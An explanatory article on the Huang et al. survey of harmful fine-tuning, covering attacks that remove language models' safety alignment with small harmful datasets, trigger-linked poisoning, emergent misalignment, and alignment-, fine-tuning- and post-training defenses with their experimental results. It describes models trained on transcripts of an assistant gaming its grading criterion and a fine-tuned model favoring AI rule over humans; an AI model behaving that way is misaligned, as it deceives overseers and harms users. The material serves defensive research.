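# Harmful fine-tuning of language models: the survey by Huang and colleagues and the defenses it classifies

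## What is harmful fine-tuning, and how does the survey organize it?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a language model's safety behavior. To build a chatbot, a company usually pre-trains a model on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It then carries out safety alignment, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Customers often adapt the model to their own needs by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset of their own. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can undo safety alignment. A few harmful examples in the customer's data may be enough, and sometimes it happens even when the data contains nothing harmful.

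In September 2024, Tiansheng Huang, Sihao Hu, Fatih Ilhan, Selim Tekin and Ling Liu of Georgia Tech published a survey of harmful fine-tuning, and they have continued to revise it into 2026. The survey describes the attacks, sorts the defenses by when a provider applies them, and recommends ways to measure both.

### How fine-tuning works and who sells it

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with desired answers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the desired answers more probable. It does this by lowering the loss, which is high when the model gives those answers little probability. A provider can do safety alignment in the same way, using alignment data that pairs harmful prompts with safe answers.

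Let f be the model's loss on the alignment data, h its loss on harmful data (harmful prompts with harmful answers), and u its loss on the user's data. Safety alignment leaves f low, and fine-tuning on the user's data then lowers u. If some of the user's examples are harmful, lowering u tends to lower h as well, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to keep f low.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many of the experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights, a typical attention matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8, a common setting, instead trains two matrices with a total of about 65,000 numbers.

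In fine-tuning-as-a-service, the user uploads data, and the provider trains the model and hosts the result. *Booster*, a set of conference slides (Huang, 2025), gives the example of a customer who wants a chatbot that answers sarcastically.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, the best-known of this kind. It stopped taking fine-tuning jobs from new organizations on May 7, 2026, and from July 2 it also turned away those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to a company email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, the remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. By then, supervised fine-tuning covered only variants of GPT-4.1, according to a user in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning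 API and platform*. The software company Tessl reported after the announcement that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

### Who controls what, and why anyone would attack

The survey's threat model describes what the user and the provider can each do. The user chooses the data and later the prompts, while the provider controls the safety alignment, the training procedure and the deployment. Of the user's n examples, a share p, called the harmful ratio, is harmful, and the rest belong to an ordinary task. For example, a dataset of 1,000 examples with p = 0.1 contains 100 harmful ones. The harmful ratio may also be zero. Providers can screen what users upload, but some published attacks pass the screening.

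Customers may fine-tune a model on harmful data by accident or on purpose. A business that collects training examples from real conversations without checking them carefully may include harmful ones unintentionally. A user who wants to hurt the company hosting the model may deliberately break the model's alignment, then present its harmful answers as evidence against the company.

The survey cites SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, to support the second motive. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, the month the survey first appeared. The bill's safety duties were also aimed at catastrophes, such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, which are far more serious than an ordinary unsafe answer from a customized chatbot. A provider still has to worry about its reputation and general legal liability, so the second motive has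 some basis, but it is more speculative than the careless one.

Hosting matters to the argument because it makes the provider answerable for the model's output. Huang and colleagues doubt that the publisher is clearly responsible, or that any defense can remain effective, when users download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Other researchers dispute this view.

### The first demonstrations

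Three papers established the attack in the autumn of 2023. In October, Xianjun Yang and colleagues reported in *Shadow Alignment* that 100 malicious examples and one hour on a single graphics processor could subvert openly available chat models, which still answered ordinary questions properly. The same month, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. In November, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues did the same to GPT-4 with 340 examples and reported a 95% success rate.

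Those models are long out of date, and the figures are weak evidence of what a provider's checks would catch now. The lasting finding is that safety alignment takes far more resources to add than to remove. Qi and colleagues also found that common, harmless datasets weakened safety, though less than harmful ones did.

### Measuring the damage

Papers on harmful fine-tuning often report two measures. The harmful score is the percentage of a model's answers to harmful test prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe, so lower is better. Fine-tune accuracy is the model's accuracy on the task the user wanted it to learn, so higher is better. A defense has to be judged on both, because it is easy to keep a model safe if it learns nothing from the user. Harmful scores from different papers are not directly comparable because research groups measure them differently. Some use a moderation model, some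 ask GPT-4 to grade answers on a five-point scale, and some only search the answers for certain strings of words.

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) tested harmful fine-tuning without a defense. They took Llama2-7B without safety alignment, aligned it by SFT on safe answers from the public dataset BeaverTails, and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from SST2, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. They replaced a share p of those examples with unsafe ones. They computed the harmful score on 500 unseen test prompts. They also ran the same fine-tuning on a model without safety alignment.

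| Harmful ratio p | Harmful score, aligned model | Fine-tune accuracy, aligned model | Harmful score, model never aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6 | 94.2 | 34.2 |
| 0.01 | 49.8 | 94.4 | 65.6 |
| 0.05 | 52.6 | 94.8 | 81.0 |
| 0.1 | 55.2 | 94.4 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 60.0 | 94.2 | 79.2 |

The values in the accuracy column hardly change, so a provider that checks only whether the model learned its task will not notice that anything went wrong.

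Even with no harmful data, nearly half of the aligned model's answers were unsafe, so the experiment shows how fine-tuning erodes an alignment that was weak to begin with. With 500 test prompts, chance alone can move a harmful score near 50 by about two points. The change from p = 0 to p = 0.01 is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, while the rise of 11.4 points at p = 0.2 is well outside that range. In the last column, the model that never had safety training scored better on clean data than the one that did, which Huang and colleagues call counter-intuitive. When 1% or more of the data was harmful, the order reversed and safety alignment clearly helped.

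The number of examples matters as well as the ratio p. With p held at 0.05, increasing the number of examples from 500 to 2,500 raised the aligned model's score from 49.6 to 61.4, slightly worse than its score with 1,000 examples at p = 0.2. A larger dataset at the same ratio contains more harmful examples and also means more training steps, and the experiment does not separate the two. Either way, a provider could not cap the damage just by capping the harmful share of an upload.

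### Harm from harmless data

The effect of fine-tuning at p = 0 is less settled. Qi and colleagues found that harmless data weakened safety, but the clean datasets in the Vaccine experiments did not effectively break alignment. The groups probably got different results because they used different data and starting models. Huang and colleagues ran an experiment in which training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not significantly raise the harmful score but did lower the loss on harmful data. Training on SST2, a set of sentences with sentiment labels, raised that loss. They suspect the difference comes from format, since GSM8K and the harmful data both pair questions with written-out answers, while SST2 uses labels.

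Later work also suggests that the damage depends on what the fine-tuning data resemble and which examples are selected. Lei Hsiung and colleagues found in 2025 that safeguards are more fragile when the fine-tuning data resemble the alignment data, so they recommended more varied alignment data. Also in 2025, Zihan Guan and colleagues showed that harmless examples that are statistical outliers within their dataset do disproportionate damage. Dongyoon Hahm and colleagues reported that fine-tuning models to carry out tasks as agents made them more likely to execute harmful ones. The survey notes that selected harmless data are a weaker attack than openly harmful data when nobody screens the upload. An ordinary customer still faces a risk at p = 0, but it varies and is hard to predict from reading the examples.

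In February 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, reported a stranger effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant did not disclose. The model then gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including answers that favored AI rule over humans. Harmful fine-tuning usually produces a model that complies with bad requests, but these questions didn't ask for anything bad. The effect went away when the training prompts gave an innocent reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class.

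Developers have since tried to exploit that last observation with inoculation prompts, which are instructions added during training that openly request the unwanted behavior. They hope the model will associate the behavior with the request and behave well without it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Dubiński and colleagues that found the same flaw in this method and two others, mixing in harmless data and further training on good behavior. After any of the three, the model looks fine on ordinary prompts but misbehaves again on prompts that resemble its training data.

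New experiments by Clarke and colleagues are evidence against the idea that less harmful data means less harm. The group fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 970 examples. Some were transcripts, under an inoculation prompt, in which an assistant games the criterion for grading its work. The others were ordinary answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt. Before training, 4.3% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned. The rate was 6.7% after training on only bad transcripts, and 15.7% when only 20% of the examples were bad. Under the normal prompt, the model trained on the 20% mix had a rate of 4.5%, so a test that left out the inoculation prompt would have missed this increase.

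How can clean data strengthen a poison? If every bad example has both the same kind of task and the same distinctive prompt (the trigger), training cannot tell which of them goes with the behavior, and it tends to settle on the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule that out, which leaves the trigger. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the share L of the unwanted trait that appears when the trigger is present is

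L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN)).

P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for the same task. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. In the corresponding experiment, the trait was answering in German, which the model picked up from number sequences written by another copy of itself that had been instructed to speak German. The rate of German answers rose from 0% to 72%. Because the constants were not measured, the formula and the experiment agree only in their general pattern, not in their exact values.

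This limits the dilution argument but does not refute it. The effect occurs only when the poisoned examples share a feature that the clean ones lack, and harmful examples scattered through a careless customer's data may have no such feature. The effect also depends on the kind of clean data. When the clean data were mathematics problems, the misalignment rate was 6.0%, no higher than without dilution. The models were small, nearly all the language-model training used LoRA, and the misalignment figures are each run's highest rate under the inoculation prompt. Even so, the experiments show that a set of examples is not necessarily safe just because a model trained on that set alone behaves well.

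### Sorting the defenses by time

The survey classifies defenses by when the provider acts, which also roughly indicates who bears the burden of each defense and how often.

An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training itself, before any user submits data. Vaccine, for instance, trains the model to withstand disturbances to its internal representations. Huang and colleagues' main argument for working at this stage is that the provider does this work only once, however many customers later fine-tune the model. However, the provider must prepare for data it has not seen, and several of these methods also require it to keep a set of harmful examples for training.

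A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the data, the prompts or the training procedure of the user's fine-tuning run. The provider may keep the model close to its aligned state, mix alignment data into the user's data, use different system prompts in training and deployment, or filter out harmful examples. The provider has to repeat this work for every fine-tuning job. With mixing, the amount of alignment data has to grow with the size of the user's dataset, which also increases the computation.

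Post-fine-tuning defenses repair the model after fine-tuning and leave the training process unchanged. Antidote, another method from the Georgia Tech group, looks for the weights most responsible for harmful output and sets them to zero. Here too, the provider bears a cost for each customized model, and the repair risks removing some of the customization the customer paid for. But it depends less on knowing what kind of data caused the harm.

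The revised survey adds a pre-training stage. Its two examples are filtering harmful material out of the original training text and using an optimizer meant to make the model's abilities less sensitive to later weight changes. Only a company that trains models from scratch can use either, and a mistake at this stage is very expensive to correct. The stage looks like a late addition, since an appendix still describes the scheme as having three parts.

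Grouping defenses by timing does not show which ones work. A table in the revision lists the data each defense's developers tested it on, and many defenses were tested only on harmful data or only on harmless data. Huang and colleagues therefore do not say which type is best against which attack. Based on how the methods work, they expect defenses that rehearse on simulated harmful data to do best against harmful data. They expect limits on how far the model can drift, and repairs after fine-tuning, to help with both harmful and harmless data. These expectations are reasonable, but no experiment comparing the defenses under the same conditions supports them.

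### How the group compiled the survey

Huang and colleagues found seed papers through keyword searches, then collected later papers that cited them. Their published record starts on September 20, 2024, with 23 papers logged that day through Google Scholar. Huang alone collected and first classified the papers, and the other authors then checked the classification. They acknowledge that the keywords may have missed papers, that one person working alone can make mistakes, and that checkers who can already see a label may be inclined to accept it. The survey also classifies the group's own methods, Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and Antidote, which is another reason for caution.

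The October 2024 version of the survey listed 25 defenses, 14 of them at the fine-tuning stage, and cited roughly 126 works. The current version cites more than twice as many works, some from February 2026. It also adds the pre-training stage, the table of tested attacks, an account of the collection method, and a new family of alignment-stage defenses, which make a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.

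The survey's paper list is on GitHub under the group's account, git-disl, along with code for several of the group's methods. A June 2026 copy on a third-party directory page, Context Awesome's *awesome_llm-harmful-fine-tuning-papers*, had 179 entries, a few of which are links to other lists. The list's description gives the survey's venue as "ACM CSUR" (the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*). The survey itself is still marked "Manuscript submitted to ACM", with the day and month of acceptance left blank.

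## How can a model be made resistant before the user's data arrive?

The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) brings together measurements showing three changes that harmful fine-tuning causes in Llama2-7B. Most alignment-stage defenses, which are applied before the user's data arrive, try to limit one of these changes.

### What changes inside the model

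The loss on the alignment data, f, rises as the harmful ratio p grows, so the model is forgetting its safety training. Fine-tuning on harmful data also lowers h, the loss on harmful data, even for harmful examples the model has never seen. The model therefore becomes more likely to give harmful answers to questions outside the uploaded data, which helps explain why a few bad examples do general damage.

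The remaining change is embedding drift. Each layer of a language model turns the text into lists of numbers, called hidden embeddings, and passes them to the next layer. Huang and colleagues ran the alignment data through the model before and after fine-tuning and found that the distance between the two sets of embeddings grew with p. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, the layer's output shifts by ΔW·x, even when x comes from a safety example that the user's data did not include.

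In the Vaccine experiments, Huang and colleagues found that embedding drift began to rise after about 1,000 fine-tuning steps, and alignment loss after about 1,500. They think the drift probably broke the alignment. The timing fits, but any large change to the weights would probably increase both, so these measurements do not establish the cause.

A provider can either try to preserve safe behavior, so that f stays low whatever the user uploads, or try to make harmful behavior hard to learn, so that h stays high or falls slowly. If preservation fully succeeded, a model could learn every harmful example in an upload and still refuse all other harmful requests. Huang and colleagues know of no method that has achieved this.

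In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), ShengYun Peng and colleagues shift a model's weights in random directions and measure how safe the model remains. They call the region around the original weights where it stays safe its "safety basin", and they use the basin's average depth as a safety score. Ordinary tests can miss differences in depth. Four chat models each complied with at most 2.5% of 520 harmful prompts, but Peng and colleagues argue that the basin better indicates how each would fare after fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random, though, so a model whose basin is deep on average could still lose its safety quickly in some directions.

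### Vaccine: training against the worst disturbance

Vaccine, from February 2024, tries to preserve safe behavior by making the model less sensitive to drift. During safety alignment it solves

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of f_ε(w) ].

Here w stands for the model's weights, ε for a disturbance added to the hidden embeddings, ρ for the maximum size of that disturbance, and f_ε for the alignment loss with the disturbance added. The model is trained to keep this loss low under the worst disturbance allowed.

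Finding the exact worst case would be expensive, so Vaccine uses a linear approximation. For each batch of alignment data, a first forward and backward pass through the model gives g_l, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings of layer l. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The disturbance for that layer is

ε_l = ρ · g_l / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the size of all the layers' gradients taken together. Suppose a model has two layers, with gradients of size 3 and 4. Their combined size is √(9 + 16) = 5, so with ρ = 2 the disturbances have sizes 1.2 and 1.6. The more sensitive layer gets the larger one, and together they use up the whole allowance of 2. A second forward and backward pass, with the disturbances added, gives the gradient that updates the weights.

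The choice of direction matters. When Huang and colleagues used random noise instead, one noise level gave a harmful score of 56.0 and a fine-tune accuracy of 73.8. The gradient method with ρ = 2 did better on both, at 49.0 and 93.6. A larger ρ makes the model safer but less accurate on the user's task, with figures of 44.2 and 89.0 at ρ = 10.

In the main experiment, with 1,000 user examples, Vaccine scored 42.8 at p = 0.05, against 52.6 for the undefended baseline, SFT. At p = 0.2 it scored 56.6, against 60.0 for SFT. With 500 test prompts, the gap at p = 0.05 is about three standard errors, while the gap at p = 0.2 could easily be chance. Each alignment step took 0.73 seconds with Vaccine and 0.37 with SFT.

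A more serious weakness is that Vaccine stops helping when the user has more data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested it again at p = 0.1 in *Lisa*, a paper on a fine-tuning-stage defense. With 1,000 user examples, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 44.7 to 34.6. With 2,000, the reduction shrank to about four points, and with 5,000, Vaccine scored 52.7 against 51.6 for SFT. This is probably because Vaccine prepares the model for a limited amount of drift, and enough fine-tuning exceeds it. Many ordinary customers have a few thousand examples, so this is a major limitation.

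*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, including Huang, 2024) presents T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine that disturbs only some of the model's layers. Disturbing roughly the first 20 layers of Llama2-7B gave a harmful score of 14.60, compared with 23.75 for disturbing all 32, so some of Vaccine's disturbances were apparently weakening the defense.

T-Vaccine chooses which layers to disturb and train by running harmful examples through the model and measuring the size of the gradient at each layer. A layer's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its gradient. At each training step, the method draws eight layers, disturbs and trains them, and freezes the rest. It recomputes the chances from time to time as the model changes.

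Averaged over five harmful ratios from 0 to 0.4, the harmful score was 19.76 for T-Vaccine, 27.95 for Vaccine and 39.49 for SFT. T-Vaccine also reduced peak memory from Vaccine's 34.25 gigabytes to 23.45, which fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Most of that saving comes from freezing layers, since SFT alone needed 33.76 gigabytes. Unlike Vaccine, however, T-Vaccine needs some harmful examples (200 in these experiments). At a harmful ratio of 0.4, nearly half of its answers were still unsafe.

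### Making harmful behavior hard to learn

Safety training may leave a model's harmful abilities largely intact. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Jain and colleagues showing that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, and that removing the wrapper brings the old behavior back. RepNoise, which Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024), tries to destroy the information underneath. In the survey's simplified form, its objective is

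RepNoise: min f(w) − λh(w) + μr(w).

The first term trains the model to give safe answers. The second, −h, raises the loss h on harmful answers, since minimizing −h maximizes h. The third, r, measures how far the embeddings of harmful text are from random noise, so lowering it makes them more like noise. The constants λ and μ set the terms' relative weights.

RepNoise changes the model as it stands before an attack. TAR, by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also rehearses the attack during training. With a single rehearsal step, its objective is

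TAR: min k(w) − λh(w − α∇h(w)).

The expression w − α∇h(w) gives the weights after one step of harmful fine-tuning, where α is the step size. TAR is designed to keep the harmful loss high at those weights, while the term k preserves the model's performance on harmless material. The full method simulates several steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues aimed for safeguards that still work after hundreds of steps.

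Booster, from September 2024, rehearses a harmful step too, but penalizes the drop in harmful loss that the step causes:

Booster: min f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)].

Dividing by the size of the gradient makes every rehearsal step the same length.

The two methods can rank the same two models differently. Suppose a simulated harmful step moves h from 2.0 to 1.9 in model A and from 5.0 to 4.0 in model B. TAR's harmful term is then −1.9λ for A and −4.0λ for B, while Booster's is 0.1λ for A and λ for B. Lower is better for both terms, so B ranks higher under TAR and A ranks higher under Booster. After one step B is still much further from harmful behavior, but it is moving toward it ten times as fast. If both losses kept falling at the same rates, B's would be lower than A's by the fourth step. Real losses don't fall in straight lines, so the example doesn't show which objective is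 better.

Huang and colleagues first tried a term like TAR's, but training became unstable. The harmful loss rose sharply, and the model ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt. With the Booster objective, h rose only from 1.58 to 1.74 during alignment, while ordinary alignment raised it to 3.92. Ordinary alignment therefore produced a model resembling B, and Booster one resembling A. When they fine-tuned both on data with 10% harmful examples, the undefended model's harmful loss fell so fast that after 2,000 steps it was well below Booster's.

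Computing Booster's exact gradient would require second derivatives, which are very expensive for a large model. Booster treats that part as constant. If w′ stands for the weights after the simulated step, each update follows

∇f(w) + λ[∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)].

This takes three forward and backward passes, one on alignment data and two on harmful data. Alignment took 1.86 hours in the experiments, compared with 0.54 for SFT and 2.69 for RepNoise.

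### How well Booster did in its developers' tests

Huang and colleagues presented Booster at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025. Their main experiment again used Llama2-7B and 1,000 user examples, mostly from the sentiment task SST2. The table shows harmful scores on 1,000 test prompts, with average accuracy in the last row.

| Harmful ratio p | SFT | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
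| 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.15 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| Average fine-tune accuracy | 90.4 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 93.0 |

The undefended model was much safer at p = 0 than in the original Vaccine experiments, where it scored 48.6, probably because the alignment data were different and more plentiful. Booster's advantage over this stronger baseline is far too large to be chance, and it does not reduce the user's accuracy. Booster also worked on newer models, cutting the harmful score at p = 0.1 from 64.3 to 11.2 on Google's Gemma2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B.

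Booster still weakens as fine-tuning goes on, though later than Vaccine. With p held at 0.1, its harmful score rose from 3.8 with 500 user examples to 50.9 with 2,500, compared with 75.3 for SFT and 73.8 for Vaccine at 2,500. It also gave little protection on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, scoring 36.7 against 40.7. That run had only 700 examples but repeated them 100 times, for about 7,000 training steps instead of the usual 2,000, so the number of steps may matter as much as the number of examples. Open-ended instructions are also more like what many chatbot customers would upload than sentiment labels are.

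The results also depend heavily on the settings. With λ = 20 the harmful score was 5.2, but with λ = 100 it was 77.2, far worse than with no defense. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings vary by task, while a provider has to choose one set before it knows what its customers will want. The defense needs relatively few harmful examples. Fifty were enough for a score of 5.1, although with 20 the score was 54.0.

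These tests used different harmful examples for rehearsal and attack, but all were of the same kind and came from the BeaverTails collection. The results therefore show that Booster can resist an attack that resembles its rehearsal, but they are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Huang and colleagues note that other researchers have found attacks that defeat RepNoise and TAR, and that this may be a weakness of alignment-stage defenses in general.

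### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Since Vaccine disturbs embeddings and Booster simulates changes to weights, a provider could use both. Huang and colleagues tried this in the Booster paper by replacing f in Booster's objective with Vaccine's f_ε. They used 500 alignment examples instead of 5,000, which made every method weaker. Averaged over five sizes of user dataset, the harmful score was 62.1 for Vaccine, 45.1 for Booster and 41.2 for the combination, so adding Vaccine to Booster helped much less than adding Booster to Vaccine. The combination was also 0.7 points less accurate than Booster alone.

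Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, built a similar hybrid called VaccineBooster. Unlike the original Vaccine, it scales each layer's disturbance separately. In the earlier example with gradients of 3 and 4, both layers would get a disturbance of size 2, so the more sensitive layer wouldn't get a larger one. Each training step needs about four forward and backward passes.

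They aligned Llama2-7B on 5,000 safety examples, then attacked it with 500 examples that were all harmful (p = 1). Before the attack, every version refused all ten test prompts. Afterwards the results were mixed:

| Method | Prompts refused after the attack | OpenAI moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 2 of 10 | 0.315 |
| Vaccine only | 3 of 10 | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 5 of 10 | 0.401 |

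Akram and colleagues suggest that disturbing the embeddings makes the content of answers safer, while Booster's term preserves explicit refusals. The evidence is thin. When they repeated the run with the same hybrid settings, the model refused four prompts instead of two, and they report that the difference in refusals is not statistically significant. The claim about content has somewhat more support, since the moderation score fell to 0.221 when they doubled ρ from 2 to 4, but that was also a single run on ten prompts.

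The experiment had no undefended model for comparison, so it did not measure how much any of the three methods helped. It also used a default weight λ of 0.001, 5,000 times smaller than the 5 used in the Booster paper, so it hardly tested Booster as its developers intended. The older combination experiment, which used 1,000 test prompts and a range of dataset sizes, is better evidence of what a hybrid can do.

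### Making an attack ruin the model

RepNoise, TAR and Booster all try to preserve the model's general abilities, which an attacker who trains for long enough can use to relearn harmful behavior. Collapse traps, which appeared in 2025, are instead designed to make harmful training destroy those abilities, so the resulting model is useless to the attacker.

*CTRAP* (2025) does this with an objective close to Booster's. In the survey's notation it is

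CTRAP: min f(w) + λC(w − α∇h(w)).

C is the loss on deliberately useless answers to ordinary questions. A training example might pair "What is the result of 1+1?" with "error error". Training computes C only at the weights reached after a simulated harmful step, so the model should behave normally unless someone takes that step. If harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in that direction, the useless answers become likely for every kind of question.

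SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), links harmful and harmless learning more directly, through a loss function designed so that training which improves the model on harmful tasks makes it worse on ordinary ones. An added gradient-ascent term strengthens the effect. The developers report that attackers ended up with either a weak attack or a badly damaged model. They acknowledge as limits that SEAM needs a set of harmless examples to define what the model should lose, and that they left for future work attacks that pursue one harmful task while deliberately protecting the model's other abilities, which a capable attacker would have good reason to try.

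If a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads harmful examples by accident and the trap works, the provider avoids hosting a harmful model but delivers a broken one, and the customer may not know why. The approach makes more sense for an open-weight model, because the developer has no later chance to intervene and a useless model is better than a dangerous one.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

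A developer that trains its own model can also filter dangerous material out of the pre-training text, as *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) does. According to Huang and colleagues, its experiments showed that this reduces the effect of harmful fine-tuning. The experiments used the WMDP-Bio benchmark, which covers hazardous biology, and let the attack change all of the model's weights, whereas most of the experiments above used LoRA.

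Filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge is in specialist texts that a filter can find. An attacker who wants to restore it has to supply the missing facts, which should take far more data than the handful of examples that can undo refusal training. Many other harms don't depend on specialist knowledge. A model that can write a business email can also write a phishing email, and no filter could remove that ability without removing ordinary writing as well.

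## How can safety be protected during fine-tuning or restored afterwards?

Alignment-stage defenses such as Vaccine and Booster weaken as fine-tuning continues, so a provider may also want to protect the model during the customer's fine-tuning run or repair it afterwards. Defenses at either point can respond to the data the customer sent.

### Four ways to change the fine-tuning run

In their survey, Huang and colleagues divide fine-tuning-stage defenses into distance limits, data mixing, prompt changes and filters.

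Constrain-SFT limits how far fine-tuning can shift the model's output probabilities, most strictly for the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer. An answer's opening usually shows whether the model will refuse ("I cannot") or comply ("Sure, here is"). Qi and colleagues, whose 2023 attack removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that protecting the probabilities at these early positions makes safety harder to circumvent.

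The survey describes the limit in terms of KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If P is the aligned model's probability for a token and Q the fine-tuned model's, the divergence is the sum of P·ln(P/Q) over all possible tokens. Suppose the aligned model opens with a refusal 90% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers that to 80%, the divergence is about 0.04. A drop to 10% gives about 1.76, nearly fifty times as much, so the limit restricts a collapse of refusals far more than a small adjustment.

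Some customers, however, need the first tokens to change. When the task is to label a sentence as positive or negative, the first token is practically the whole answer. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that on Llama3-8B, Constrain-SFT lowered accuracy on the sentiment task SST2 from the 94.5% of ordinary fine-tuning to 87.8%. It did not lower accuracy on GSM8K math problems, which have longer answers.

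*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens to protect by their identity rather than their position. It compares the probabilities that an aligned model and its unaligned base version give each token on harmful questions, and treats the 50 tokens with the largest differences as "safety tokens".

SafeInstr, from 2023, mixes safety examples into the user's data so that the model stays safe while it learns the user's task. Later work on the Paraphrase method suggests that this helps more when the safety examples imitate the format and prompting style of the user's data.

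PTST changes only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's prompt. It uses a general prompt during fine-tuning and a safety prompt at deployment. This probably works because fine-tuning ties new behavior partly to the system prompt used during training. If so, PTST may share a weakness with inoculation prompts, since the unwanted behavior could return when a prompt resembles the training data. A provider that hosts the model controls the system prompt but not what users write after it.

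### Lisa: alternating between two datasets

Lisa, from May 2024, is a more elaborate way of mixing in alignment data. Training alternates between an alignment state, which uses the provider's alignment data, and a user state, which uses the customer's data. By default, each cycle spends 100 steps in the alignment state and 900 in the user state.

Alternating 100 alignment steps with 900 user steps does little on its own. With 10% harmful data, Huang and colleagues measured a harmful score of 48.4, against 51.6 with no alignment steps. Reversing the ratio lowered the score to 37.3 but would make customization very slow. They noticed that the model drifted a long way between switches and suspected that this drift was undoing the alignment.

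Lisa therefore adds a proximal term, which penalizes distance from the weights at the last switch. If w is where the last user state ended, the next cycle is

alignment state: find v that minimizes f(v) + (η/2)‖v − w‖²

user state: find the new w that minimizes u(w) + (η/2)‖w − v‖².

The constant η sets the strength of the penalty. In a model with a single weight w, let the alignment loss be f = ½w², which is lowest at 0, and the user loss be u = ½(w − 10)², which is lowest at 10, and suppose that training reaches the minimum in each state. Without the penalty, the weight alternates between 0 and 10, and because the user state comes last, the customer receives a model at 10 with no trace of the alignment data. With η = 1, the alignment state moves the weight from w to v = w/2, and the user state then moves it to (10 + v)/2. Starting from 0, the user states end at 5, then 6.25, then 6.56,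 and the weight settles into alternating between 3.33 and 6.67.

A larger η narrows the swing but slows the learning. With η = 9, the model ends up swinging between 4.74 and 5.26, but its first cycle moves it only from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues prove that Lisa converges if η is large enough relative to how sharply the gradients can change. Convergence means only that training settles, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is safe.

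The main experiment on Lisa used Llama2-7B and 5,000 user examples, mostly from SST2. The table averages results over five harmful ratios from 0 to 0.3 and includes runs with only one of Lisa's two parts.

| Method | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.28 | 95.32 |
| Alternation only | 46.12 | 95.18 |
| Proximal term only | 32.46 | 87.02 |
| Lisa (both) | 39.58 | 94.75 |
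| Vaccine, then SFT | 46.86 | 94.47 |
| Vaccine, then Lisa | 32.86 | 93.97 |

The proximal term provides most of the safety. Used alone, it keeps the model close to where it started, which keeps it safe but makes it worse at the user's task. Adding alternation recovers nearly all of the accuracy but reduces safety somewhat. Combining Vaccine with Lisa gives the best result in the table, even though Vaccine by itself barely helped with this much data. The combination is about as safe as the proximal term alone and almost seven points more accurate.

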